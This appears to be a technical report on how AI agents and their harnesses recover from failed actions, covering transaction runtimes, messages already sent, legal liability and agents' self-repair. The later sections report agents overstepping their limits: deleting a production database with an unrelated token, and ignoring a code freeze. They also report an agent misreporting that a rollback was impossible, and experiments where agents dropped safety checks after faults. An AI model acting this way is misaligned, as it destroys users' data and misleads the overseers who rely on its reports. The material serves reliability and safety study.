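If a service does not support idempotency keys, the harness can check whether the original request succeeded before retrying. A matching refund in the provider's list shows that it did, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that it failed, because the request may still be on its way. If the harness sends another request at that point, both may succeed. It should therefore wait and check again, and if it still can't be sure, leave the decision to a person.

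*Reconciliation* catches errors that the other two methods miss. For example, a program could compare the provider's refunds with the company's invoices every night and flag any refund that appears twice or in only one set of records. Reconciliation finds a double payment only after the money has gone, but without it the company might never notice.

### When a language model writes the requests

An ordinary program retries a payment by resending the same request, but a language model asked to retry writes a new one, which may contain a different amount or reason. If the harness attaches the original idempotency key, the provider may reject the changed request, and if it attaches a new key, the provider may pay twice. The harness should therefore store the original request and resend it without calling the model again.

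An agent's steps are also less predictable than those of an ordinary saga. The designer of a saga knows the sequence in advance, but an agent often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, argue that developers cannot write recovery code for every path an agent might take. Their solution is to log what the agent did and work backwards from the log.

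A model can also generate a compensating action that looks right but isn't. For example, if asked to undo "cancel invoice", it might create a new invoice with a new number, which leaves the original cancelled and breaks the link to the customer's payment.

An agent may also lose track of the rules its recovery has to follow. Chang and Geng asked Claude 3.7 to revise a Thanksgiving plan after a guest's flight was delayed three hours. The new plan left the oven unattended and allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive, although the instructions ruled out both. Newer models may do better, but there is no good reason to rely on a model's memory when a log can supply the same facts.

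Finally, restoring the agent from a checkpoint leaves outside services as they are, so the agent may repeat its actions.

### Atomix: separating execution from settlement

One way to reduce the need for compensation is to delay effects until the task is ready to finish. Atomix, a runtime (a layer of software between the agent and its tools), separates executing a tool call from *settling* it, which means making its effects final. Each tool has an *adapter*, a short piece of code that names the resources a call may touch, supplies an idempotency key and classifies the effect. The class determines what happens when the agent makes the call:

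- A *reversible* effect, such as a hotel booking, happens immediately, and the adapter supplies a compensation.
- A *bufferable* effect, such as a change to a local file, waits in a staging area.
- An *irreversible* effect, such as an email, waits at a gate, and the agent receives a notice that the call is in a queue.

Once no calls are running, the harness *seals* the transaction, and Atomix accepts no further reads or effects into it. Atomix then has to check whether earlier work could still change anything the transaction relied on. It gives transactions numbers called *epochs* to put them in order, and each resource has a *frontier* that marks how far the work on it has finished. The commit rule is:

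*commit T only if frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may change*

Here *e(T)* is the transaction's epoch. Suppose one agent is changing a customer's address at epoch 5, and the refund agent has read the same customer record at epoch 6. The record's frontier cannot reach 6 until the address change commits or aborts, so the refund agent's transaction waits. If the address change commits, the refund agent's copy of the record is out of date, and Atomix aborts the refund agent's transaction so that it can restart with fresh data.

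When a transaction commits, Atomix releases the waiting effects and treats the reversible ones as final. When a transaction aborts, Atomix discards any effects still waiting and runs the compensations in reverse order of dependency. A failed tool, an out-of-date read or a veto from a developer's check can cause an abort. Atomix marks each effect of an aborted transaction as clean, leaked or unresolved, and reports the leaked and unresolved ones to the operator.

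In the refund example, an adapter could classify both the refund and the email as irreversible. Atomix would then hold them until the invoices were in order and release them one after the other. If one succeeded and the other failed permanently, Atomix could only report this *partial commit*, because software outside the two services cannot make them succeed or fail together.

### How well Atomix recovers

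Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery with GPT-4.1 on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service requests. They made tool calls fail at random in five ways, including the one in the refund example, where the call takes effect but the reply never arrives. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task without duplicate, leftover or uncompensated effects.

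At a fault rate of 30% per call, Atomix achieved clean success in 57% of runs. *Checkpoint replay*, which restores the agent's saved state and runs it again, achieved 53%. Six other methods, including sagas and running without protection, achieved between 0% and 7%.

Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by one task (17 against 16) and were still statistically tied on the full set of 114 tasks, so the test gives no reason to prefer Atomix. The test was also deliberately harsh, with a 30% fault rate that gives a run of ten calls only about a 3% chance of avoiding every fault. The percentages therefore do not predict how often an agent would recover in ordinary use.

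Atomix has a clearer advantage over checkpoint replay when an effect is irreversible. In 500 trials, an agent tried to send an email as part of a transaction that should have aborted. Atomix sent none of these emails, while checkpoint replay sent 200 and sagas sent 400. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid transactions, so Atomix did not achieve its result by blocking every email.

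However, two other methods also leaked none. The first, *try-confirm-cancel*, has a tool reserve an action and later confirm or cancel it, and needed 50 lines of code per tool. The second combined locks, a write-ahead log and rollback, and needed 30. Atomix needed 17, so in this test it was more convenient than these two methods but no safer.

Another synthetic test combined faults with competing agents and irreversible messages. At the 30% fault rate, 65% of runs were clean under Atomix and 25% under checkpoint replay. Three other methods had 62% or 63% clean runs, again a statistical tie with Atomix.

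### Cordon: checking the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. File changes go into *shadow state*, a copy that the agent can read but that does not affect the real files. Messages and other outgoing actions go into an *outbox*. Each entry records the destination, the content, the authority for sending it, an idempotency key and the earlier results that led to it.

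Cordon checks the task as a whole before releasing anything. In one example, an agent reads application logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message for colleagues. Each tool call looks routine, but together they could leak the key outside the company. Cordon traces the message back to the logs and can stop it before it is sent.

Before committing, Cordon writes a *commit manifest* that lists the changes it is about to make final and the effects awaiting release. The manifest serves much the same purpose as a database's write-ahead log. After a crash, Cordon's response depends on how far the task had got:

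- If the transaction was ready but no command had run, Cordon aborts it.
- If commands had partly run, a person has to review the task, because Cordon cannot prove how far they got.
- If the check was under way, Cordon returns to it.
- If the manifest existed, Cordon compares it with the staged files. It finishes the commit if they match and rolls back if they do not.
- If an outgoing action may already have left, Cordon does not resend it without evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

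These rules suit the refund well because they don't let the harness treat an unknown outcome as a success or a failure. They may also leave a person with work to do, but that seems better than having the harness proceed on an unverified outcome.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the check on 45 workflows they had built, each of which led to a policy violation, such as leaking a secret or deleting too many files. An unprotected agent committed all 45 violations. Existing defences stopped 14 before they took effect and detected another 5 afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45.

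The comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage. The researchers wrote the workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, the kind Cordon looks for, and compared it with their own imitations of existing defences rather than finished products. The test also measured how well Cordon prevents bad effects, not how well it recovers half-finished work.

In a separate recovery test of 15 trials based on five scripted failures, Cordon restored the files in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Standard restore commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences. These trials involved only local files, so they provide no evidence about recovering from a payment.

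Holding effects back lengthened the average run on the 45 workflows from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when people approved every risky step. It did not noticeably reduce the agent's success on ordinary tasks from two public benchmarks.

### Who writes the compensation, and who triggers it

Some effects have to happen before a task can continue, so a runtime still needs a way to reverse them. A different part of the system reverses effects in each of SagaLLM, RAC and STRATUS. Of the three, STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), designed for agents that repair cloud services, relies least on a model's judgement when undoing an action.

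| System | Who or what supplies the compensation | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, when it turns the plan into code | A failed step, or a validating agent that rejects a result |
| RAC | The application's developer, otherwise the tool's developer, otherwise a language model | A tool error that retries and alternatives do not fix, or an error found by a separate check |
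| STRATUS | Software that records the earlier state of each resource | A crash, or a severity score that is higher than before |

**SagaLLM** gives a language model the most responsibility. According to Perera and colleagues, it relies on the model to find the compensating action for each tool call and the inputs for that action. Chang and Geng use separate agents with short contexts for validation, so that they are less likely to forget a constraint. They evaluated the system on planning problems, such as organizing a Thanksgiving dinner, which test whether a plan respects its constraints more than whether the system can reverse a real booking.

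**RAC** records every tool call in a log. If a call fails, RAC retries it unless the error looks permanent, then asks a model for an alternative tool. If that also fails, RAC compensates for the earlier calls in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's context. Developers can name a tool's compensation in their own settings or in the tool's Model Context Protocol description, and a model chooses one only if they haven't.

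RAC has two weaknesses that matter for the refund. Its published procedure marks a call as pending, completed, failed or compensated, with no separate status for an unknown outcome. If RAC counted a lost reply as a failure, it might pay the customer a second time through an alternative tool. RAC also assumes that a tool has no side effects if no compensation can be found for it. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, but it would treat a sent email as harmless because the email can't be unsent.

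In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent was then supposed to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs and SagaLLM in one, while ordinary agents never succeeded. With the more capable GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. RAC relied on the model to find the compensations, so this is some evidence against leaving that job to a model, though three runs are very few.

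The comparison with SagaLLM is also weak, because SagaLLM's published code did not work and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. When they removed the limits on tokens and planning rounds for a scheduling task with permanently broken machines, the repaired version ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. A system that can trigger its own compensations therefore needs a limit on how often it does so, similar to Erlang's restart limits.

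**STRATUS** uses a measured score to decide whether to keep a repair:

*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines*

Before an agent runs a batch of up to 20 commands, STRATUS records the system's state. It keeps the result only if the system has not crashed and its severity score is no higher than before. In one example, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and an undo agent restores the earlier state by working back through the recorded actions.

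Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that severity never exceeds its starting level at the points where other agents can observe the system. They assume that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing a batch restores the earlier state exactly, but acknowledge that perfect undo is impractical for some application data and outside interactions. Severity can still rise while a batch is running, and although other agents cannot observe this, people using the cloud service may experience it.

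STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents on two benchmarks of cloud repairs. Its method suits cloud platforms because many can return a resource to a recorded state. STRATUS also rejects any action it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can undo, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it. Applied strictly to the refund example, this rule would forbid the refund.

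For an agent that makes payments, it is probably best to have a fixed rule trigger a compensating action that a developer has written and tested. Effects with no compensating action should wait for a final check, as they do in Atomix and Cordon.

### What the runtimes depend on

Like Khan's SoundGate, these runtimes protect only the calls that pass through them. Cordon blocks unsupported operations it recognises, or records them for later review, but it can't reverse effects it never observed.

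They also depend on people describing the tools correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong effect class, 300 of 500 invalid emails were sent. In another test, adapters left out some of the resources a call touched, which led to 66 violations in 200 trials. The disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility ratings suggest that such mistakes are likely in practice.

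The runtime can fail too. The Atomix prototype runs as a single process, and its developers have checked its protection against duplicate actions after a crash only with small tests of individual components. An agent that hangs can also keep other transactions waiting until the harness times out, a milder version of the blocking problem in two-phase commit.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, includes STRATUS among the systems that can roll back an agent's actions. The review found that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, with only one study of agent applications in production.

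*Always-On Agents* found rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, even though many of its searches targeted rollback and related topics. That count combines restoring an agent's memory, compensating for a partly finished workflow and reversing an effect in the outside world. Even fewer works reversed outside effects, and none of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored data had become corrupted, or what resources it required.

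## What happens to messages and promises the agent has already made?

Rollback can restore a database record, but it can't erase what a recipient has learned from a message. A customer may plan her spending around a promised refund, or another company's agent may act within seconds. After the agent stops, its owner's options depend on how far the message has got and what the recipient has done about it.

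### From draft to reliance

| Stage | Where the message stands | Options when the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | It exists only in the agent's workspace | Discard it, or keep it for whoever takes over |
| Queued | It is waiting in an outbox or a mail scheduler | Hold, rewrite, discard or release it |
| Delivered | The recipient can read it but has not acted on it | Recall it if the channel allows, and otherwise correct it |
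| Relied upon | The recipient has acted on it | Honour it or make good the loss, and correct it to prevent further loss |

Some chat and email systems let a sender withdraw a message, but a customer who read a promise before it was withdrawn won't know whether it still stands. The sender therefore usually needs to send a correction as well.

The sender often can't tell whether a recipient has relied on a message. A mail server can confirm that it accepted an email, but not whether the customer has since booked a holiday because of it. It is safer to assume that the recipient has relied on the message once they have had time to act. A person may take hours to act, but another agent may take seconds, as in the *Airlock* experiment.

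### When holding a message does harm

Holding every queued message is often the cautious choice. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers stops with a message in the queue that promises a supplier $5,000 on Friday, and nobody knows whether the payment has been approved. The harness should hold the message, because a false promise may lead the supplier to order materials it can't pay for, while hearing about a real payment a day late would do little harm.

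Suppose a pharmacy's agent stops with an unsent message telling a customer not to take last week's tablets, because the label gives the wrong dose. If the harness holds this message over a weekend, the customer keeps taking the tablets. A cancellation can be just as urgent. If a hotel allows free cancellation until 6 p.m. and the harness holds the message until 7 p.m., the guest has to pay for the room.

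A simple rule covers these cases. Let *p* be the probability that the message is wrong, *W* the loss from sending a wrong message and *D* the loss from delaying a correct one. Holding is better when:

*p × W > (1 − p) × D*, or equivalently *p > D / (W + D)*

If *W* is $500 and *D* is $5 for the supplier, the harness should hold the promise when there is more than about a 1% chance that it is wrong. If *W* is $100 for the pharmacy, to cover a wasted phone call and a new pack, and *D* is $10,000, the harness should send the warning unless it is more than 99% likely to be wrong.

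These figures are invented, and the pharmacy result depends heavily on *W*. A false warning could lead a patient to stop taking a medicine she needs. If *W* is therefore also $10,000, the threshold falls to 50%. A malfunctioning agent may also have queued the same false warning for thousands of people, so a person should check any large batch before it goes out.

A harness can't work all this out from a message's text after the model has stopped, so the developer would have to decide in advance, for each type of message, whether the harness should hold, send or discard it at a stop, and how long a hold may last. The outbox in Cordon already records each message's destination and the authority for sending it, and could store these two settings too.

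### What an abandoned task owes

Computer scientists who study groups of interacting agents often treat a promise as an object with its own status. Munindar Singh and his colleagues write it as *C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)*, meaning that the debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Sending the email in the refund example would create *C(company, customer, the customer paid twice, the problem is fixed by Friday)*.

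Singh (2019), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, lists the operations that can change a commitment:

- **Create** establishes it.
- **Detach** makes it unconditional, because the antecedent has come true.
- **Discharge** satisfies it.
- **Cancel** withdraws it, which is normally the debtor's act.
- **Release** frees the debtor, which is normally the creditor's act.
- **Delegate** puts a new debtor in place of the old one, who remains ultimately responsible.
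- **Assign** puts a new creditor in place of the old one.

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* sets out a life cycle in which a debtor who cancels a commitment while it is still conditional merely terminates it, but one who cancels after the condition has come true violates it. For example, a company that has promised $50 to anyone who returns an old router can withdraw the offer without violating its commitment only until a customer sends one back. In the refund example, the customer has already paid twice, so the promise would be unconditional from the moment the email arrived.

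Singh's list does not include crashes. His earlier paper, *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, explains that it shouldn't, because commitments are evaluated in the world, not in any agent's mind. If the harness loses its memory or restores a checkpoint from before the email, the company still owes what the agent promised in it.

An operator's stop command doesn't release an agent from a promise, because the operator is not the creditor, the party to whom the promise was made. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests how agents handle apparent cancellations in a simulated workplace chat. An agent has promised to do something once a condition is met, such as making a booking when an agenda is final. A later message, such as a relayed remark or a notice from a bot, appears to cancel the promise. The agent can ask the creditor, who may confirm the cancellation, leave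 the decision to a delegate or reply that the booking is still needed. If an agent that is about to stop has no time to ask, it should leave the promise on record as open.

The abandoned refund therefore leaves several obligations unmet. The company owes the customer $480 whether or not the email goes out. The agent was also supposed to finish the correction for its employer, so the harness should pass that work to a named member of staff. If the agent had told an accounts agent to wait for the new invoice, it must also send that agent either the invoice or a notice to stop waiting.

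After an agent crashes, someone has to be able to find the commitments it has not yet met. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a record for each piece of delegated work. The record lists the parties, the requested outcome, the agreed terms, the current status and what each party must do in that status. When an agent delegates part of its work to another, links between the records show which commitment supports which. A supervisor could follow those links from a crashed agent to everyone waiting for it.

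### What agent-to-agent protocols leave undefined

The protocols companies can use today record much less. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard through which a *client* gives a task to a *remote agent*, possibly at another company, without seeing that agent's memory or tools. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the statuses a task can have. *Completed*, *failed*, *canceled* and *rejected* are final. *Input required* and *authentication required* interrupt the task, which can then continue.

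"Cancel" means different things in A2A and in Singh's terminology. In A2A, the client, who is the creditor, sends the cancel request, so it is closest to what Singh calls a release. When the remote agent gives up, which Singh would call cancelling, the task becomes failed or rejected. In both cases, the task's status covers only what the remote agent owed the client, not anything it has also promised a customer.

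Suppose a client asks a remote agent for a $480 refund and then cancels. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. Even if the task becomes *canceled*, the client can tell from that status only that the task ended before completion, not whether the money moved or whether anyone reversed the payment. The task record can hold outputs, past messages and a written explanation, but it has no dedicated field for external effects. If the client repeats the cancel request, it may receive an error because the remote side has already deleted the task.

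A task's final status is permanent. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* explains that a follow-up needs a new task, which can refer to the old one. This keeps the records tidy, because each task has one fixed result. But the protocol has no rule that carries the old task's obligations over to the new one, so an unfinished refund can be lost if nobody opens a new task for it.

The client may also stop listening too early. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for the cancel command in a pre-1.0 version of A2A, tells developers to expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it. The Tasks extension of the Model Context Protocol lets a client delete everything it has stored about a task as soon as it sends the cancel request. The server may still finish the work, so a refund could go through after the client has deleted the identifier needed to look it up. A careful client would keep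 the identifier until it had seen a final status and checked any payment with the provider.

When a task is waiting for input, A2A has no field to specify how long the remote agent will wait or what it will do if no answer comes. If the client's agent has stopped, the remote agent may keep a customer's record locked while it waits for a reply that nobody is preparing. The Model Context Protocol gives each task a time-to-live, after which the server may mark the task as failed and delete it. This limits how long the task record lasts, but it doesn't determine what happens to a partly completed refund.

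Companies can fill some of these gaps themselves, because A2A accepts extra data and agreed extensions. For example, two firms could agree to include a reply deadline and a list of actions already carried out. Without such an agreement, each side has to guess what the other assumes.

### Does the promise bind the company?

A company can be liable for a misleading message even when the message creates no contract. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later, and Air Canada refused the reduction.

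In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal read the airline's defence as implying that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares paid and the bereavement fares, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

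The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but this did not help Air Canada, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A company that puts a correction on a status page, or only in its own accounts, may therefore be no better protected. The correction should quickly go to whoever received the original message. Air Canada had five days to get a correction to Moffatt before the second purchase, though by then Moffatt had already made the outward trip. An employee acknowledged the chatbot's "misleading words" only in February 2023.

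The case has limited weight as a precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, and Air Canada never submitted the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company that did submit its terms might fare better. It also concerned a chatbot that misdescribed a policy, whereas the refund agent would be promising that the company will act. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, treats the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

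In the United States, an agent can also bind its owner by contract. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Maine's version (*§9414. Automated transaction*) allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. A stopped agent may therefore leave behind a contract that nobody at the company has seen.

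The Act's rules on correcting errors mostly protect the person dealing with the agent. Under Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can escape its effect only if the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake and the person reports it promptly on discovering it. A customer who orders ten printers instead of one might qualify, but a company whose own agent promises $4,800 instead of $480 would have to rely on other law, such as the ordinary rules on mistake.

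Companies can get some protection by agreeing in advance on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, the first can avoid the effect of an error that the second would have caught by following it. For example, two firms whose agents trade with each other could agree that each agent must confirm any amount above $1,000. A company whose agent stopped partway would be protected only if the agent had followed the procedure until it stopped.

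### The scheduled email

In the refund example, the email promising the money by Friday is still in the queue, so the company has not yet made that promise. The harness should hold the email because the promise is probably wrong. Nobody knows whether the refund went through, and even if it did, the money may not arrive by Friday.

It should not hold it indefinitely. A customer who has complained and hears nothing may ask her bank to reverse the charge. If the refund then goes through as well, the company could pay her twice. A sensible limit might be the end of the working day, which leaves time to look up the refund. What happens next depends on the answer:

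- **The refund exists.** The company replaces the email with one that gives the amount, the date of the request and the usual time for the money to arrive.
- **The refund failed.** The new email acknowledges the double charge and explains that the company is arranging a refund. It gives no date until a member of staff has one that the company can keep.
- **The outcome is still unknown when the limit expires.** The harness sends a short text that a developer wrote in advance. It acknowledges the double charge, explains that staff are checking the refund and gives a contact address.

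In each case the harness deletes the original email, so that it can't go out after its replacement and contradict it.

If the agent had stopped an hour after the email went out, the customer would already have an unconditional promise. The company should then write to her before Friday with a realistic date. If she has arranged to pay her rent on Friday with the $480, a correction may come too late to prevent a bank charge, and the company should offer to cover it. The company could instead keep the promise by sending the money through a faster channel, but only after cancelling the first refund or confirming that it failed.

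## What happens when an agent tries to repair its own error?

An ordinary program usually halts when it hits an error its programmer did not foresee, while a language-model agent usually tries something else. This second attempt may finish the task or do more damage than the original error.

### Why agents improvise

Suppose a program asks a payment provider for a refund and the provider replies "permission denied". The program then does only what somebody wrote in advance. If the programmer wrote a branch for that reply, such as alerting a member of staff, the program follows it. Otherwise, it ends with an error.

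When an agent's action fails, the harness passes the error message to the model like any other result, and the model generates another action. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual responses to a failure: repeating the operation, choosing another tool, switching to another written procedure or making a new plan. After a "permission denied" error, the new plan might be to look for a credential that works.

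Developers have good reason to want agents to repair their own errors. Most errors are small, such as a mistyped file name or a busy server, and few users would want to be contacted about each one. But the same repair loop also handles serious errors.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its production database, which held its customers' live records, to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the steps the next day:

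1. The agent was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for testing, when it met a credential mismatch.
2. Without asking anyone, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
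4. It sent Railway a single deletion request, and Railway's system asked for no confirmation. The volume held the production database, which disappeared along with its backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

The next morning, a Saturday, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the rental companies reconstruct the rest from payment histories, calendars and emails.

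Railway confirmed the last two steps. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Deletions through Railway's web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Crane's account is the main source for what happened in staging before that.

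Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that the token in this case had the broadest access available. He admitted that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. But none of the limits he described restricts a token to one kind of operation, so Crane still has a point that a token for managing domains should not be able to delete a database.

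Crane and Abdelwahab also differ about the backups. Crane believed the backups had been on the deleted volume and were gone. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

News reports conflict on whether PocketOS got its data back. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes the loss of the most recent months as permanent. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data but that a three-month gap remained. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a later post by Crane announcing the recovery, which the article describes as apparently complete. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane and Railway's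 chief executive both confirmed the recovery.

The later statements are more convincing. Jacobs's version matches Crane's first post, written before the recovery, and The Deep Dive's gap is the period missing from the old backup, which Railway's disaster backups should have covered. PocketOS therefore probably recovered all its data about two days after the deletion, though no outside party seems to have checked. The deletion still doesn't count as a reversible action, because for more than 30 hours neither Crane nor Railway knew whether recovery was possible, and nothing suggests that the agent had checked before it sent the request.

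### What the confession is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents the reply as an admission on the record.

The agent's explanation of the deletion is weak evidence of its reasons. The model generated it afterwards, as a plausible continuation of a conversation that already contained the outcome and a request for an explanation. It would probably have produced a fluent explanation whatever had caused the deletion. The guess about staging may well be correct, because it fits the known facts. But an investigator should rely on the log of tool calls, which shows what the agent read and sent, and on any reasoning text the harness saved before the deletion.

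### Replit and a later case

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had explicitly forbidden changes during what programmers call a code freeze. He reported that the agent then told him the database could not be rolled back, but he tried anyway and the rollback worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have abandoned recoverable data.

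A case from July 2026 ended worse. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test environment and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data. Opus 5 is a newer model than the one PocketOS used, so better models have not eliminated this kind of confusion.

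These cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because successful repairs rarely make the news. Experiments give a better idea of how repairs usually go.

### When a repair drops a safety check

Ma and colleagues tested whether agents keep a task's safety checks when one of the checks breaks. In one of their examples, an agent must scan a report for sensitive information, confirm that it has authorization, and then upload the report. If the scanner is down, the agent could use another scanner, which would preserve the protection, or upload the report unscanned, which would complete the task without that protection.

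The researchers built 12 tasks of three kinds: changing files after backing them up, uploading files after scanning them, and querying databases after validating access. Seven models attempted each task under three conditions: no faults, random faults, and faults aimed at the protective step. The researchers judged the 756 runs by what happened to the files, uploads and queries, and ignored the agents' own reports.

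After a fault in the protective step, agents dropped the protection in 41 of 249 completed runs (16%), compared with 9 of 247 (4%) after a random fault. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still finished the task, so someone who looked only at the result would have counted them as successes.

Repair was not the main cause of missing protection, however. The agent skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs without any fault (33%). With targeted faults, protection was missing in 49% of runs, or about 123, and in only a third of those (41) was it lost after the fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a targeted fault, but only because it usually hadn't used one. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 of its targeted runs, so agents do not inevitably drop protections after a fault.

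A second experiment, with four of the models, varied how many times the protective service failed and how it reported the failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. Clearer error messages made little difference overall. Agents dropped the protection in 43 of 143 runs after an explicit failure message and in 48 of 142 when the service reported the status as unknown.

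In 68 runs, a verification tool correctly reported that the protection was missing, and the agent went ahead anyway. This resembles the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, in which agents often received evidence of an error and did not use it. A harness therefore has to block the next step when a check fails, rather than rely on the model to act on the result.

The researchers caused the faults deliberately, to imitate an attacker who overloads a scanner, so these percentages don't predict how often agents drop protections in ordinary use. Several of the models, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, were also old by 2026. The study includes none of the Claude models involved in the PocketOS deletion and the later ones.

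### Carrying on or going back

An agent that notices its error still has to choose between repairing the damage from its current state and returning to an earlier one. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. A run ended in failure if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

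The researchers tested four strategies. *Continue* kept the agent's files and conversation and let it keep working. *Restart* reset everything after a failure but passed on notes from earlier attempts. *Safety review* was the same as Continue, except that a small second model could block any action it classified as unsafe. *AgentRewind* saved the files and conversation at every step, so the agent could restore both to any earlier step and keep a note about what had gone wrong.

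| Strategy | Tasks completed with GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62% | 34% |
| Restart | 78% | 43% |
| Safety review | 34% | 36% |
| AgentRewind | 88% | 51% |

AgentRewind had the best average results over three runs with both models, though with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over Restart could be due to chance.

One task shows how a repair in place can look right and still be wrong. GPT-5.4 mini had to fix a program that reads astronomy files and to produce a catalogue of sample files. Six of the samples were deliberately corrupt and had to stay unchanged. Under Continue, the agent ran the catalogue script with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid ones. It then made new corrupt files. The program correctly rejected them, but they were not the originals, and the agent never met the last requirement. Under Restart, the agent got the originals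 back each time but lost its completed work on the program, and failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the step just before it, used the correct setting and met all ten requirements.

In another test, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed under Continue and resumed each one twice from the same point. Agents that could rewind rescued 30% of the runs, compared with 8% for agents that carried on from where they were stuck.

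Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the researchers returned the conversation to an earlier step but left the changed files in place, GPT-5.4 completed 44% of the tasks, fewer than under Continue. Agents that act on outside services could have the same problem, because AgentRewind restores files in the agent's workspace but does not reverse changes made elsewhere. As with any checkpoint, an agent that rewound past a refund request might send it again, unless its note mentioned the refund.

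The benchmark also favours rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues built it themselves, and many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks by other researchers, AgentRewind's lead over Continue was much smaller. AgentRewind completed 83% and Continue 79%, a difference of about four tasks, while Restart completed 71%. In both benchmarks, the agent learned from an outside check that its work was wrong. An agent in an office often has no such check and may not realize it has anything to repair.

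### The case for letting agents repair

An agent that halted at every error would finish few long tasks. Suppose a task needs 50 tool calls, and each has a 2% chance of hitting a passing fault such as a busy server. An agent that halts at the first error finishes about 36% of such tasks. If it retries each failed call once, and the retries also fail 2% of the time, it finishes about 98%.

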